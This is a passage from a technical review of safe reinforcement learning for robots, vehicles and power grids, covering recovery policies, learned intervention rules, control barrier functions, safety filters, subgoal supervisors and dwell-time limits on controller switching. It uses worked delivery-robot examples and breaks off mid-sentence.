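Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, add a second trigger for recovery. Their critic outputs an estimate of risk together with an estimate of its own uncertainty, and the recovery policy takes over if either is too high. The critic works in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and produces four numbers for each state and action: a mean m and three values ν, α and β that describe how much evidence supports it. The uncertainty is the variance

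σ² = β / ( ν (α − 1) )

so doubling the evidence ν halves the variance. Training penalizes the critic for claiming strong evidence when its prediction is far from the target.

At the doorway, a risk of 0.08 corresponds to log-odds of −2.44. If σ² is 0.5, one standard deviation is 0.71, and adding it gives log-odds of −1.73, or a risk of 0.15. The true risk is therefore well within the critic's plausible range. With an uncertainty limit of 0.4, the recovery policy would take over even though 0.08 is below the risk threshold. If the critic were wrong but confident, with σ² at 0.1, the robot would still go forward.

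In SEVI, the recovery policy learns entirely from recordings of people steering the robot away from near-failures, because practising recovery near a failure can cause damage. Shithil and Liu tested the method on two simulated manipulation tasks and on a real robot arm that learned to insert a USB plug. SEVI had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than recovery-based safe reinforcement learning. The extra trigger also blocks harmless but unfamiliar actions, which could slow learning, but SEVI had the highest final success rate of the methods they compared. They do not claim that SEVI is guaranteed to prevent violations.

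### Two options and several constraints

*Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) describes switching between reward and safety in terms of options. The task option can start in states free of risk and stops when a constraint is at risk of being violated. The recovery option starts in those risky states and stops when the task policy can safely resume. A high-level policy switches between the two options.

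Recovery RL fits this description if the state that the supervisor receives includes the task policy's proposed action. An initiation set contains only states, but Recovery RL's rule also depends on the proposed action. In the same state, it may allow a proposal to wait but overrule a proposal to move forward.

The recovery option's single policy becomes a problem when there are several constraints. Zhou and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing. Recovery RL removed the conflict between reward and safety, but the two safety aims still conflicted inside the recovery policy. With a high weight on avoiding collapse, the policy ignored obstacles. With a low weight, the robot tended to avoid collisions by collapsing in front of obstacles.

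Their method, Objective Suppression, changes the weights from state to state during training. It multiplies the task objective by

exp( −κ × total estimated risk )

and multiplies each safety objective by the estimated risk of breaking that constraint, with κ set by the designer. With κ at 3, a collision risk of 0.4 and a collapse risk of 0.1, the task objective keeps 22% of its weight. Avoiding a collision counts four times as much as avoiding a collapse, if their base weights are equal. In a state where the two risks were reversed, so would be the emphasis. Zhou and colleagues applied this to both the task policy and the recovery policy. They also tested it in a driving simulator, where the constraints were to avoid collisions and stay in lane:

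| Test and method | Task reward | Collisions | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.47 | 0.42 (collapse) |
| Walking, with suppression, κ = 3 | 1,215 | 4.36 | 0.43 (collapse) |
| Walking, with suppression, κ = 1 | 1,176 | 2.93 | 0.54 (collapse) |
| Driving, Recovery RL | 124.8 | 0.24 | 33.4 (out of lane) |
| Driving, with suppression | 83.2 | 0.078 | 13.0 (out of lane) |

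A single policy with a fixed penalty had about 70 collisions in the walking test, so most of the improvement there came from Recovery RL itself. In the driving test, suppression cut collisions by two thirds but also cut the reward by a third, which Zhou and colleagues call a small decrease. Their version of Recovery RL did not pretrain its critic on staged accidents, although Thananjeyan and colleagues had found pretraining critical, so the comparison probably understates what the original method can do.

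Zhou and colleagues, several of whom worked at the self-driving company Nuro, also tested a variant on the company's driving data. Compared with Recovery RL alone, it reduced the collision rate by 2% and harsh braking by 38%. They then deployed the method on real vehicles and reported similar performance but gave no figures.

### A price for each intervention

A fixed threshold responds to the size of a risk, whether or not the recovery policy can reduce it. Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, replaced the threshold with a learned decision about when to intervene. They treat the problem as a Markov game, in which two players with separate objectives act in the same environment. The players are a task agent and a safety agent:

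task agent: maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

safety agent: maximise E[ Σ γᵗ ( −L(sₜ, aₜ) − c Iₜ ) ]

In both lines, aₜ is the executed action, whichever agent chose it. R is the task reward, L is the safety cost, and Iₜ is 1 when the safety agent has control and 0 otherwise. The penalty c is a fixed positive number that the designer chooses. Without it, the safety agent could keep control throughout, and the robot might never deliver anything.

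At each step, the task policy and the safety policy each propose an action. A third policy, the intervention policy, acts as a learned supervisor and chooses between them. The safety policy is deterministic, so random exploration stops while it has control.

Mguni and colleagues show that the best intervention policy compares two forecasts of future safety cost. It intervenes when

expected cost if the task agent acts − expected cost if the safety agent acts ≥ c

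where both forecasts include the price of any later interventions. Suppose c is 0.02 and the cost is the number of collisions. In a doorway, intervening cuts the expected number from 0.08 to 0.04. In the middle of a dense crowd, it cuts the number only from 0.15 to 0.14, because people may bump into the robot whatever it does. With Recovery RL's threshold at 0.10 and accurate estimates, the two methods make opposite decisions:

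| Place | Collisions avoided | Recovery RL | DESTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 0.04 | Task policy continues | Safety agent intervenes |
| Dense crowd | 0.01 | Recovery policy takes over | Task agent continues |

DESTA's rule is also less affected by some errors in the estimates. If both forecasts for the doorway were 0.03 too low, the difference between them would still be 0.04.

### What the convergence proofs cover

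Mguni and colleagues prove that, for any fixed task policy, repeatedly applying the intervention rule leads to the safety agent's best possible value. Each round takes the better of intervening and not intervening in every state, then updates the forecasts. The proof resembles the one for the option shield, except that each round multiplies the gap between two sets of starting forecasts by at most γ. With γ at 0.99, at most 37% of the gap remains after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 500.

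They also prove that a version of Q-learning reaches the same value from experience. Another theorem shows that when value estimates are weighted sums of fixed features, the final error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error those features allow, a factor of about 7 when γ is 0.99.

These results assume a fixed task policy, so they apply to a safety agent added to a finished policy. They do not show that two agents learning at the same time will converge. The proven rule also did not work well in practice, because learning the forecasts and the intervention policy together was unstable, so Mguni and colleagues trained the intervention policy with a standard algorithm, using the safety agent's rewards.

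### Lunar Lander, Frozen Lake and a choice of routes

Lunar Lander is a simple simulator in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. It has no built-in definition of safety, so Mguni and colleagues counted a violation whenever the craft strayed more than a fixed horizontal distance from the centre. They compared DESTA with six other learners, including Lagrangian methods, over five training runs each. DESTA had the highest score and the lowest safety cost in evaluation, and the lowest safety cost per step during training.

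In the version of Frozen Lake used to test DESTA, an agent crosses a grid to a goal that gives a reward of 100, but only 70% of the time. Entering a dangerous square has a safety cost of 10. From the start, the agent can earn the same reward by going right or down, but going down leads into danger. The safety agent learned to force a move to the right at the first step, and most of its interventions were in the same corner of the grid. DESTA solved the task faster than the alternatives and with the lowest safety cost. The safety agent's objective excludes the noisy reward, which may explain part of the advantage.

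A third test had several one-way routes to a goal, the shortest of which passed through an unsafe zone. Each location in the zone had a 50% chance of a safety cost of 100. DESTA learned to take the shortest safe route, which earned 70 points, while other methods went through the zone for its higher reward. The safety agent also worked with task agents that had not trained alongside it. It made an unsafe pretrained policy safe without stopping it from solving the task, and did the same for a shortest-path algorithm that had no information about the danger.

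The penalty c for intervening was different in each test. In Frozen Lake it was 0.1, so, ignoring discounting, an intervention was worthwhile if it cut the chance of entering a dangerous square by at least one percentage point. In the route test it was 5, so an intervention had to cut the chance of a penalty of 100 by at least five percentage points. Mguni and colleagues did not compare DESTA with Recovery RL, so their results do not show whether a learned intervention policy works better than a threshold.

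### Are the two objectives really decoupled?

Mguni and colleagues describe earning reward and avoiding violations as fully decoupled tasks. The safety agent's objective contains no task reward and the task agent's contains no safety cost, so neither agent has to weigh one against the other. The designer still has to make that tradeoff when setting c.

With c at 0.02, the safety agent does not intervene in the dense crowd, even though intervening would avoid 0.01 expected collisions. If the robot meets five such crowds on a trip, this adds up to 0.05 avoidable expected collisions, more than twice the operator's budget. Lowering c to 0.005 would make the safety agent intervene in the crowd as well, but it would also interrupt deliveries more often. The parameter c thus has the same role as the collision penalty in the Lagrangian method, but DESTA has no rule that adjusts c to meet a budget.

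The intervention penalty also ignores how much task reward an intervention loses. The best mix of the robot's two routes corresponded to a penalty of 85.7 points per collision. At that rate, avoiding 0.04 collisions in the doorway is worth 3.4 points, and avoiding 0.01 in the crowd is worth 0.86. Suppose that intervening in the doorway makes the robot abandon a delivery worth 13 points, while intervening in the crowd makes it wait for one step and lose 0.15 points. The operator would want the robot to continue through the doorway and wait in the crowd, but the safety agent intervenes in the doorway and not in the crowd.

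Long recoveries have a further disadvantage because the safety agent receives a penalty of c for every step it controls. If it has to back the robot six steps out of the corridor, the total penalty is 0.12 before discounting. Avoiding an expected 0.04 collisions no longer justifies that penalty, although the danger is the same as in the doorway.

The task agent's objective depends on the safety agent too, because it includes the reward from every executed action. Suppose that takeovers in the corridor add 24 steps to a trip. The corridor is then worth 10 − 3.6 = 6.4 points, less than the detour's 7, and a task agent that learns this will switch to the detour. If the designer raises c until the takeovers stop, the corridor is again worth 10 and the task agent should switch back. Changing only the safety agent can therefore change the route. The task agent also has no direct incentive to avoid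 collisions that don't reduce its reward, so it may come to rely on the safety agent to prevent them.

All of DESTA's policies learn from the executed action, so the task agent learns less from takeovers. If the safety agent always overrules a certain proposal, the task agent gets no data on what that proposal leads to. The same rule made Recovery RL fail on the block-lifting task. Mguni and colleagues report no test of relabelling the data with the proposed action. Their tasks were simpler, which may be why DESTA succeeded without it.

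When the task agent is frozen, only the safety agent adapts to the other. Engineers who replace the task agent still have to check the safety agent again, because its forecasts are based on a particular task policy acting between interventions.

### When the recovery policy is unreliable

The 2026 systems discussed here keep Recovery RL's separate recovery policy and do not penalize each intervention. SafeExplorer replaces the learned critic with a boundary set by the designer. The recovery policy takes over when a simulated walking robot's height or tilt is too far from a normal standing posture. The boundary widens during training, so the task policy gradually gets more freedom.

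Daneshmand and colleagues tested SafeExplorer on three simulated robots, with ten training runs each. Compared with standard PPO, it reduced falls during training by a factor of 255 on HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner, 43 on the four-legged Ant, and 21 on a model of the Unitree Go1 robot. Its final reward was at least as high as PPO's. These figures apply only when a working recovery policy already exists.

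The recovery policy was weak on Ant, where 8.7% of its interventions ended in a fall. SafeExplorer still reached the target reward in all ten runs, while none of five alternatives reached it in any run. One reason is that the task policy also learned to imitate the recovery policy, using only its successful interventions. Imitation added about 2,500 points of reward on Ant and 1,000 on Go1, but slightly reduced it on HalfCheetah, where recovery seldom failed.

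One of the alternatives, called Recovery RL, was an adaptation that used relabelling inside PPO, with SafeExplorer's boundary and recovery policy in place of a learned critic. Relabelling did poorly in that setting, but the result doesn't show how the original off-policy method would have done.

A task policy that always trained with a recovery policy may also be unsafe without one. Daneshmand and colleagues intend to keep the recovery policy active after training. They bound how much removing it could change the return, but with γ at 0.99 the bound is informative only if the task policy would spend less than 1% of its time outside the boundary.

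*Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026) instead uses a critic that estimates the smallest safety margin that would occur if the recovery policy took over now. For the delivery robot, the margin might be the distance to the nearest person minus half a metre. If the robot would pass people at 1.2, 0.7 and 1.0 metres while backing out, the smallest margin is 0.2 metres, and the state counts as recoverable.

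This estimate depends only on the recovery policy, so it doesn't go out of date when the task policy changes. Recovery RL's critic does, because it predicts the combined behavior of both policies. The 2026 method also prevents the critic from classifying a state as recoverable if the margin there is already negative. This check catches only violations that have already begun. If the critic overestimates the recovery policy's ability to get out safely while the robot is still clear of everyone, the robot can continue until the recovery policy has no safe path left.

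## Enforcing safety below the supervisor

A recovery policy acts only when the system is already close to danger. Designers can instead put the safety limit in the layer that turns the supervisor's choices into commands, so the system stays safe whichever task the supervisor is pursuing. This works only if that layer always has a safe action available.

### Control barrier functions

Suppose the delivery robot must stay at least half a metre from anyone standing ahead of it in the corridor. If x is the distance to that person in metres, the robot is safe as long as

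b = x − 0.5

is zero or more. The function b is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the robot has at least one action that satisfies

db/dt ≥ −μ b

where μ is a positive constant. The general definition replaces μb with any strictly increasing function of b that is zero when b is zero. The condition lets the robot approach the limit, but ever more slowly. If it holds at every moment, b never falls below its starting value times e^(−μt), so it can't become negative. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) gives a general proof of this property, known as forward invariance: a system that starts inside the safe set stays there.

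When the robot approaches a stationary person at speed v, b shrinks at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ μ(x − 0.5):

| Distance to the person | b | Speed limit, μ = 1 | Speed limit, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 | 2.0 m/s | 4.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 | 1.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 | 0.1 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

A larger μ lets the robot brake later. If the corridor policy asks for 1.2 m/s at a distance of one metre and μ is 1, a safety filter reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s, the nearest speed that meets the condition. *FAITH* (2026) writes this kind of filter as a small optimisation problem:

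minimise ‖a − a_task‖² subject to the safety condition

where a_task is the action that the task policy proposed. With a suitable model of the system's motion, the barrier condition is linear in the action. The problem is then a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly enough to repeat at every step.

The hard part is finding a function b for which every safe state has a safe action. If the person walks towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, the limit becomes v ≤ μ(x − 0.5) − 0.5. At half a metre, the robot must reverse at 0.5 m/s or faster. If it can't, no action satisfies the condition, and b is not a barrier function for that situation.

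Another difficulty arises when the command sets the acceleration instead of the speed, because acceleration does not change b immediately. Designers then apply the condition twice. They define h = μb − v, which is the margin below the speed limit, and require dh/dt ≥ −μh. With μ at 1, this gives

acceleration ≤ b − 2v

so a robot moving at 1.5 m/s towards a person 2.5 metres away must brake at 1 m/s². The guarantee requires both b and h to be zero or more at the start. If the person steps out of a doorway when the robot is only 1.5 metres away, b is 1 but h is −0.5, and the guarantee does not apply.

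If the motors are imperfect, a weaker guarantee still holds. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a system under disturbances can still stay inside a somewhat larger set. For example, if μ is 1 and the robot may exceed its commanded speed by up to 0.05 m/s, it can come as close as 0.45 metres to a stationary person.

### Skills with barriers built in

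*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) puts barrier functions inside the options of a hierarchical system for teams of vehicles. Each vehicle's supervisor chooses among five options: cruising, speeding up, slowing down, and changing lane to the left or right. An option ends when it reaches its target, such as a new speed, or runs out of time. The supervisors learn together from shared data, but after training each chooses based on what its own vehicle observes.

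At each time step, the chosen skill solves a quadratic program for steering and acceleration. The program minimises a quadratic cost, subject to two kinds of condition:

- a barrier condition for every nearby vehicle, obstacle and road edge, which the action must satisfy;
- a condition that moves the vehicle towards the skill's target, which the action may break at a cost.

If the supervisor chooses to speed up behind a slow car, the vehicle gives up the target speed and keeps its distance. A neural network learns the weights in the cost function and the parameters of both kinds of condition by computing how small changes to them would affect the program's solution.

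Ahmad and colleagues prove that the skills are safe if every constraint holds when it first applies and the chosen actions satisfy the barrier conditions from then on. They do not prove that such an action always exists. A vehicle between two others might have none, because braking and acceleration are limited. The network also sets the parameters for the shape and size of the safety region around a vehicle, and the only stated lower limit is that they stay positive. A region smaller than the vehicle would therefore satisfy the theorem without preventing a collision.

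In tests on five simulated road layouts, success meant that a vehicle reached its destination without crashing or leaving the road. The table shows the version trained with an on-policy algorithm:

| Road layout | Full method | Best rival | Skills chosen at random | Skills without barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 99% | 48% | 94% | 0% |
| Intersection | 97% | 73% | 86% | 14% |
| Roundabout | 99% | 85% | 68% | 0% |
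| Bottleneck | 99% | 75% | 65% | 0% |
| Tollgate | 99% | 11% | 91% | 0% |

The success rate was close to 100% from the beginning of training, as one would expect if the barriers, rather than experience, prevent most crashes. The baselines had neither a hierarchy nor a model of the vehicle, so the gap between them and the full method does not isolate the benefit of a supervisor. Increasing the baselines' safety penalties did not close the gap, and at the bottleneck, multiplying the penalties by ten lowered the best baseline's success rate from 75% to 66%.

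When skills were chosen at random, success at the bottleneck fell to 65%. This result is harder to interpret because Ahmad and colleagues do not report how many of the failures were crashes. Some may be vehicles that got stuck until time ran out. If the barriers made every skill safe, poor choices by the supervisor would cause delays but no crashes.

Even the full method fell short of 100%. One likely reason is that the barriers used a simplified model of a car, while the simulator used a more detailed physics engine.

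Ahmad and colleagues reused skills trained at the intersection by training new supervisors to apply them on the merging road and the roundabout. Success was 96% on both, compared with 99% for skills trained there. They found that alternating updates between the two levels worked about as well as training one after the other, although joint training is often unstable. The barriers may help by limiting how much a skill's behaviour can change.

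### Testing proposals on a power grid

A barrier function needs a formula for how the system moves. When the actions are switches and the physics is complicated, a designer can instead test each proposed action in a simulator. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) used this approach in a simulated electricity network. A transmission line's loading is the fraction of its thermal limit in use, so a line with a loading above 1 is overloaded.

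The upper level proposes either doing nothing or disconnecting one line. A fixed filter simulates the next step and rejects any proposal that would push a line's loading above a threshold. According to the main text, the threshold is 1 and the filter searches for the nearest safe action, but according to the appendix, the threshold is 0.98 and the filter replaces a rejected proposal with doing nothing. The upper level proposes single actions and has no task policies below it, so this hierarchy is simpler than the robot's.

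Malik trained the policies on a small grid and ran two main comparisons. In the stress test, a line on that grid failed at the start of each episode. In the transfer test, the policies controlled a much larger grid without retraining. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps:

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line failure | No hierarchy, no filter | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
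| Line failure | No hierarchy, with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Line failure | Hierarchy with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | No hierarchy, no filter | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Larger grid | Filter only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Larger grid | Hierarchy only | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Larger grid | Hierarchy with filter | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

Safety in the stress test depended on the quality of the policy, although Malik describes the two as independent in this system. Even with the filter, the non-hierarchical policy had an average peak loading of 1.14. The hierarchical controller stayed well below the limit with only one veto in every four episodes, so its own choices must have prevented most overloads, perhaps partly because its reward already penalised them. The stress test did not include a hierarchy without a filter, so the filter's contribution there is unknown.

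A filter that simulates only one step can miss a violation that is further ahead but already unavoidable. Suppose the delivery robot is 0.8 metres from a person and must stay at least half a metre away. It moves at 1 m/s and can brake at no more than 1 m/s², so it needs 0.5 metres to stop but has only 0.3. A one-step test still allows it to continue, because a tenth of a second later it will be about 0.7 metres from the person. A valid barrier function would have slowed it earlier. Malik proposes longer simulations as future work, particularly for overloads that spread with a delay.

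The results on the larger grid give little support to the claim that hierarchy is necessary. All four controllers lasted the full 200 steps, and the plain policy's peak loading was almost the same as the full system's. The hierarchy without a filter came closest to overload. Malik describes the filter-only controller in one place as random actions with a filter and in another as a trained policy with a filter, so it is unclear what it was. The preprint still contains drafting notes, including an instruction to replace two figures, so other details may also be unreliable.

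### Supervisors that set subgoals

Some supervisors choose a destination instead of a policy. The delivery robot's supervisor might output a point three metres down the corridor, and a single low-level policy would drive there. Designers then don't have to train a separate policy for every job, and the supervisor can combine short trips in ways nobody planned.

Having the supervisor choose subgoals also makes safety harder to test. An engineer can run the corridor policy a thousand times and count collisions, but can't do this for every subgoal, because the supervisor can choose from infinitely many points. The route to a point may be dangerous even if the point itself is safe. The supervisor can also set a subgoal that the lower level can't reach.

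*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* presents one such system, ITES. Its supervisor sets a new subgoal every 10 or 20 steps, depending on the task. Two learned models help both levels avoid danger. The cost model estimates the probability that a nearby position is safe. The world model averages several neural networks' predictions of the next state, given the current state and action. Both models start with data from 30,000 random steps, so the method allows some unsafe events before the main training.

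The supervisor's training objective combines four aims:

- earn task reward;
- choose subgoals that the robot can reach in the available steps;
- choose positions that the cost model considers safe;
- keep the expected cost of the rest of the episode within the cost budget.

The Lagrangian method addresses the last aim. The cost model alone was not enough, because the supervisor learned to place subgoals in safe areas behind obstacles, so the lower level had to find a long way around.

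The low-level policy has its own safety term. During training, a short path towards the subgoal is simulated, with the policy choosing each action and the world model predicting the result. The path lasts a random number of steps, n, and the cost model evaluates only the final position. If subgoals are 10 steps apart, n ranges from 1 to 9. A path that is dangerous at its sixth and seventh steps is therefore penalized in about two of nine checks, which is enough to discourage it over many updates. Adding up the danger at every simulated step made training less stable and led to more violations.

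These imagined trips affect only training. In the published algorithm, the robot executes the low-level policy's actions directly, so nothing blocks a dangerous action as it occurs. ITES is weaker than a barrier or a filter in this respect, but it doesn't need a formula for the system's motion or a trusted simulator.

### Results in Safety Gym and longer tasks

Safety Gym is a benchmark in which simulated robots travel to goals among hazard zones. A robot receives a cost of 1 for each step it spends in a hazard. The ITES tests limited the average cost per episode to 40, so a robot could average 40 steps per episode in hazards and still meet the limit. The PointGoal1 task uses a simple robot that turns and moves forward, and CarGoal1 uses a two-wheeled car. A sparse version of PointGoal1 gives a reward only for reaching a goal.

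The table shows average reward, with average cost in brackets. All the rivals use a single policy without a hierarchy:

| Method | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | PointGoal1, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITES | 19.6 (32.8) | 18.3 (21.7) | 8.64 (33.5) |
| FOCOPS | 14.97 (33.7) | 15.23 (31.7) | 7.64 (22.9) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.96 (25.8) | 13.27 (21.7) | 6.85 (32.6) |
| CUP | 14.42 (19.0) | 6.14 (36.1) | 1.76 (12.9) |
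| TD3-Lagrangian | 15.75 (56.2) | 8.21 (53.7) | 0.07 (64.7) |
| SafeDreamer | 12 (10.3) | 6.6 (0) | 0.5 (3.2) |

ITES earned the most reward on all three tasks and stayed within the limit. On the sparse task, it far outperformed CUP (1.76) and TD3-Lagrangian (0.07), two of its three weakest rivals, but FOCOPS earned 7.64, about 12% less than ITES, with a cost about a third lower. An operator who valued safety beyond what the limit requires might prefer FOCOPS.

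SafeDreamer, which plans with a larger learned model, was the safest method on every task but had among the lowest rewards. On CarGoal1 it never entered a hazard, but its reward was about a third of ITES's. The extra caution has no value under a limit of 40, though under a hard constraint SafeDreamer's result would be the only acceptable one for CarGoal1.

ITES had a clearer advantage on longer tasks. In a C-shaped maze, a four-legged robot using ITES reached the goal in 88% of tests, with an average cost of 15.2 against a limit of 25. With SafeDreamer, CUP and FOCOPS, the robot never reached the goal, and costs were low mainly because it stayed where it was. With ITES, the robot also reached the goal in 35% of tests in a harder maze, and a robot arm succeeded in 42% of tests of an object-pushing task. The average cost was below the limit in both.

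The limit held on average but not in every case. In the C-shaped maze, the average cost was 15.2, with a reported spread of 17.3. The spread could not be that large if every cost were between 0 and 25, so some costs must have exceeded 25.

Experiments in the same maze showed why both levels need a safety term. Safety costs varied more when only the supervisor's objective included safety, because the robot could break the limit on its way to a safe subgoal, and they were higher when only the lower level included it. ITES had a 42% lower safety cost than a hierarchical method that had only a Lagrangian penalty at the upper level, with about the same success rate.

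### Using subgoals only in training

The supervisor can also disappear once training ends. Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals*, trained a subgoal policy only to help a single safe policy learn. Their method, SPEIS, looks for a subgoal near the middle of the journey by minimising

max( steps from here to the subgoal, steps from the subgoal to the goal )

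For a journey of 20 steps, a subgoal at the halfway point scores 10, while one after five steps scores 15. The safe policy then learns to act towards the distant goal as it would towards the nearer subgoal. It also receives a Lagrangian penalty for moving too close to obstacles. A collision ends the episode with a large penalty, so subgoals on dangerous routes appear further away.

In Safety Gym, Angulo and colleagues compared SPEIS with the same method without the safety penalty, and with SAC-Lagrangian, which has the penalty but no subgoals:

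| Robot | SPEIS: success / collisions | No safety penalty | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 92.5% / 2.5% | 88.6% / 11.1% | 53.6% / 3.5% |
| Car | 74.8% / 5.1% | 75.8% / 23.9% | 56.2% / 4.1% |
| Four-legged | 79.2% / 5.8% | 74.1% / 20% | 2% / 10% |

In the car tests, SAC-Lagrangian had slightly fewer collisions than SPEIS, but it often stayed in place instead of trying to reach the goal. In a separate driving simulator with narrow corridors, it solved none of the harder tasks, while SPEIS solved 84%. A planner with a complete map did better than SPEIS in Safety Gym, reaching the goal in 95% of the car tests with about the same collision rate.

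SPEIS is fast because it runs one policy, but it lacks some benefits of a hierarchy. An operator has no subgoals to inspect or veto while the robot is moving, and can't replace the supervisor without retraining the driving policy.

### When the supervisor doesn't know what the filter will block

A filter changes the results of the supervisor's choices. Suppose engineers add the half-metre barrier after the delivery robot's supervisor has stopped learning. The trip through a busy corridor now takes 60 steps and earns only 4 points, but the supervisor still sends every parcel that way. The robot is safer but earns 3 points less per delivery than it would by taking the detour. *FAITH* likewise points out that a fixed task policy can be a poor choice once a filter changes its actions.

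A policy that is unaware of the safety filter may also attempt unsafe actions repeatedly. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier reports of this problem, though its main result concerns when filtering need not reduce the best achievable return. The robot would then stand in front of a group of people, repeatedly trying to exceed its speed limit, until they moved.

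Training with the filter in place lets the supervisor learn that the corridor is worth 4. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains each task policy with the same filter it will have in deployment, so training includes the consequences of being overruled and the policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary interventions. The HMARL-CBF supervisors have this advantage too, because the barriers are part of the skills from the start.

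A policy trained on reward alone may not learn to stop proposing unsafe actions. One metre from a person, the filter limits the robot to 0.5 m/s, whether the corridor policy outputs 0.5 or 1.2 m/s. The reward is the same in both cases, so it doesn't train the policy to choose the safe speed. The policy may come to depend on the filter, as a task policy can come to depend on a recovery policy.

Designers can break this tie by penalising interventions. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) lists three kinds of penalty in earlier work: a constant amount for each intervention, an amount proportional to the correction, and an amount specific to the type of filter. With a proportional penalty, the policy learns from

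reward − w × ‖executed action − proposed action‖

where w is a weight. If w is 0.1, asking for 1.2 m/s costs 0.07 points and asking for 0.6 m/s costs 0.01, so every move towards the safe speed helps. A constant penalty would be the same for both requests, and the policy would benefit only when it stopped triggering the filter altogether. Here the task side pays for causing interventions, whereas in DESTA the safety agent pays for making them.

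The penalty can also affect the supervisor's choices if its estimate for each option includes the penalties accumulated while the option runs. Suppose the barrier lengthens a corridor trip to 24 steps and makes ten corrections of 0.7 m/s each. The trip earns 9.4 points before penalties. With w at 0.1, the penalties total 0.7 and the supervisor still chooses the corridor. With w at 0.4, they total 2.8, the corridor is worth 6.6, and the supervisor switches to the detour. If the filter is reliable, switching loses 2.4 points per delivery just to avoid harmless corrections. A designer who can retrain the corridor policy would do better to penalise that policy, which can learn to command lower speeds, than to make the supervisor avoid the corridor.

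Even when interventions are not penalized, their number indicates how well a policy fits its filter. Malik's hierarchical controller survived all 200 steps both in the stress test and on the larger grid, but vetoes rose from 0.25 per episode in the stress test to 12.4 on the larger grid. The policy was evidently proposing far more actions that would cause overloads on the unfamiliar grid. A low count is less informative, since a policy that always proposed doing nothing could trigger few vetoes and still let the grid fail.

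## Making the handover itself safe

A supervisor can make a system unsafe even if every policy it chooses would be safe on its own. If it switches too often, no policy has time to correct the errors the previous one left. It can also switch to the fallback controller too late, when the system is already in a state the controller cannot recover from.

### Two stable controllers that fail together

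Suppose the delivery robot is following a line down the middle of the corridor. Let x be its sideways offset from the line and y its heading error, in suitable units. A straightening controller halves the heading error at every step but lets the robot drift sideways in the meantime. A centring controller halves the offset, but has to turn the robot to do it:

straightening: x′ = 0.5x + 2y, y′ = 0.5y

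centring: x′ = 0.5x, y′ = 2x + 0.5y

As matrices, with a semicolon between the rows, these are

A = [ 0.5, 2 ; 0, 0.5 ] and B = [ 0.5, 0 ; 2, 0.5 ]

Each controller is stable, which means that it brings any starting error to zero if it stays in control. The combined effect of k steps of straightening is

Aᵏ = 0.5ᵏ × [ 1, 4k ; 0, 1 ]

and 0.5ᵏ shrinks faster than 4k grows. The same holds for centring, with the two errors exchanged. But if the supervisor alternates between them at every step, the errors grow:

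| Step | Controller | Offset | Heading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Centring | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | Straightening | 4.25 | 1 |
| 3 | Centring | 2.1 | 9 |
| 4 | Straightening | 19.1 | 4.5 |

The centring controller turns the offset into a heading error, which the straightening controller turns into a larger offset. Neither controller runs long enough to remove the error it causes.

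### A minimum time between switches

The usual remedy is a minimum dwell time, the time a controller must stay in charge before the supervisor may switch again. *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) cites a proof that a sufficient dwell time exists whenever all the controlled systems are stable. For discrete-time linear systems, the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives a theorem by Geromel and Colaneri for computing one by solving a set of matrix inequalities.

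The robot's two controllers are simple enough to work out by hand. If each runs for the same number of steps per turn, the errors eventually change by this factor over a full cycle of two turns:

| Steps per turn | Factor per cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 |
| 2 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.39 |

Turns of four steps are slightly too short. Turns of at least five steps are enough, even if their lengths vary, because k steps multiply the overall error, √(x² + y²), by at most 0.5ᵏ(2k + √(4k² + 1)). This bound is 0.63 for five steps and smaller for longer turns.

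A supervisor that occasionally needs to switch quickly can follow a looser rule that sets a minimum average dwell time. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) explains that some intervals may then be shorter than the limit as long as the average is longer. However, *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (2024) constructs a system that is stable under a strict minimum but unstable when the same dwell time is required only on average. A longer average makes that system stable again.

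Waiting longer between switches helps only if the controllers are stable. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) notes that slow switching is not enough when some controllers are unstable, and that the system must also avoid spending too much time under those controllers. A learned task policy usually comes with no proof of stability, so forcing it to stay in control for longer could make the system less stable.

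### Estimating the waiting time from data

Calculating a dwell time normally requires a model of the system. Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, estimate it while learning the model. They study a linear system with several modes, each with unknown dynamics. An outside process specifies the next mode after each switch, and the algorithm decides when to switch and how to control the system until then. Their motivating example is switching a patient's treatment, which could be dangerous before the patient has had time to respond.

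Their safety condition limits the size of the state s from one switch to the next:

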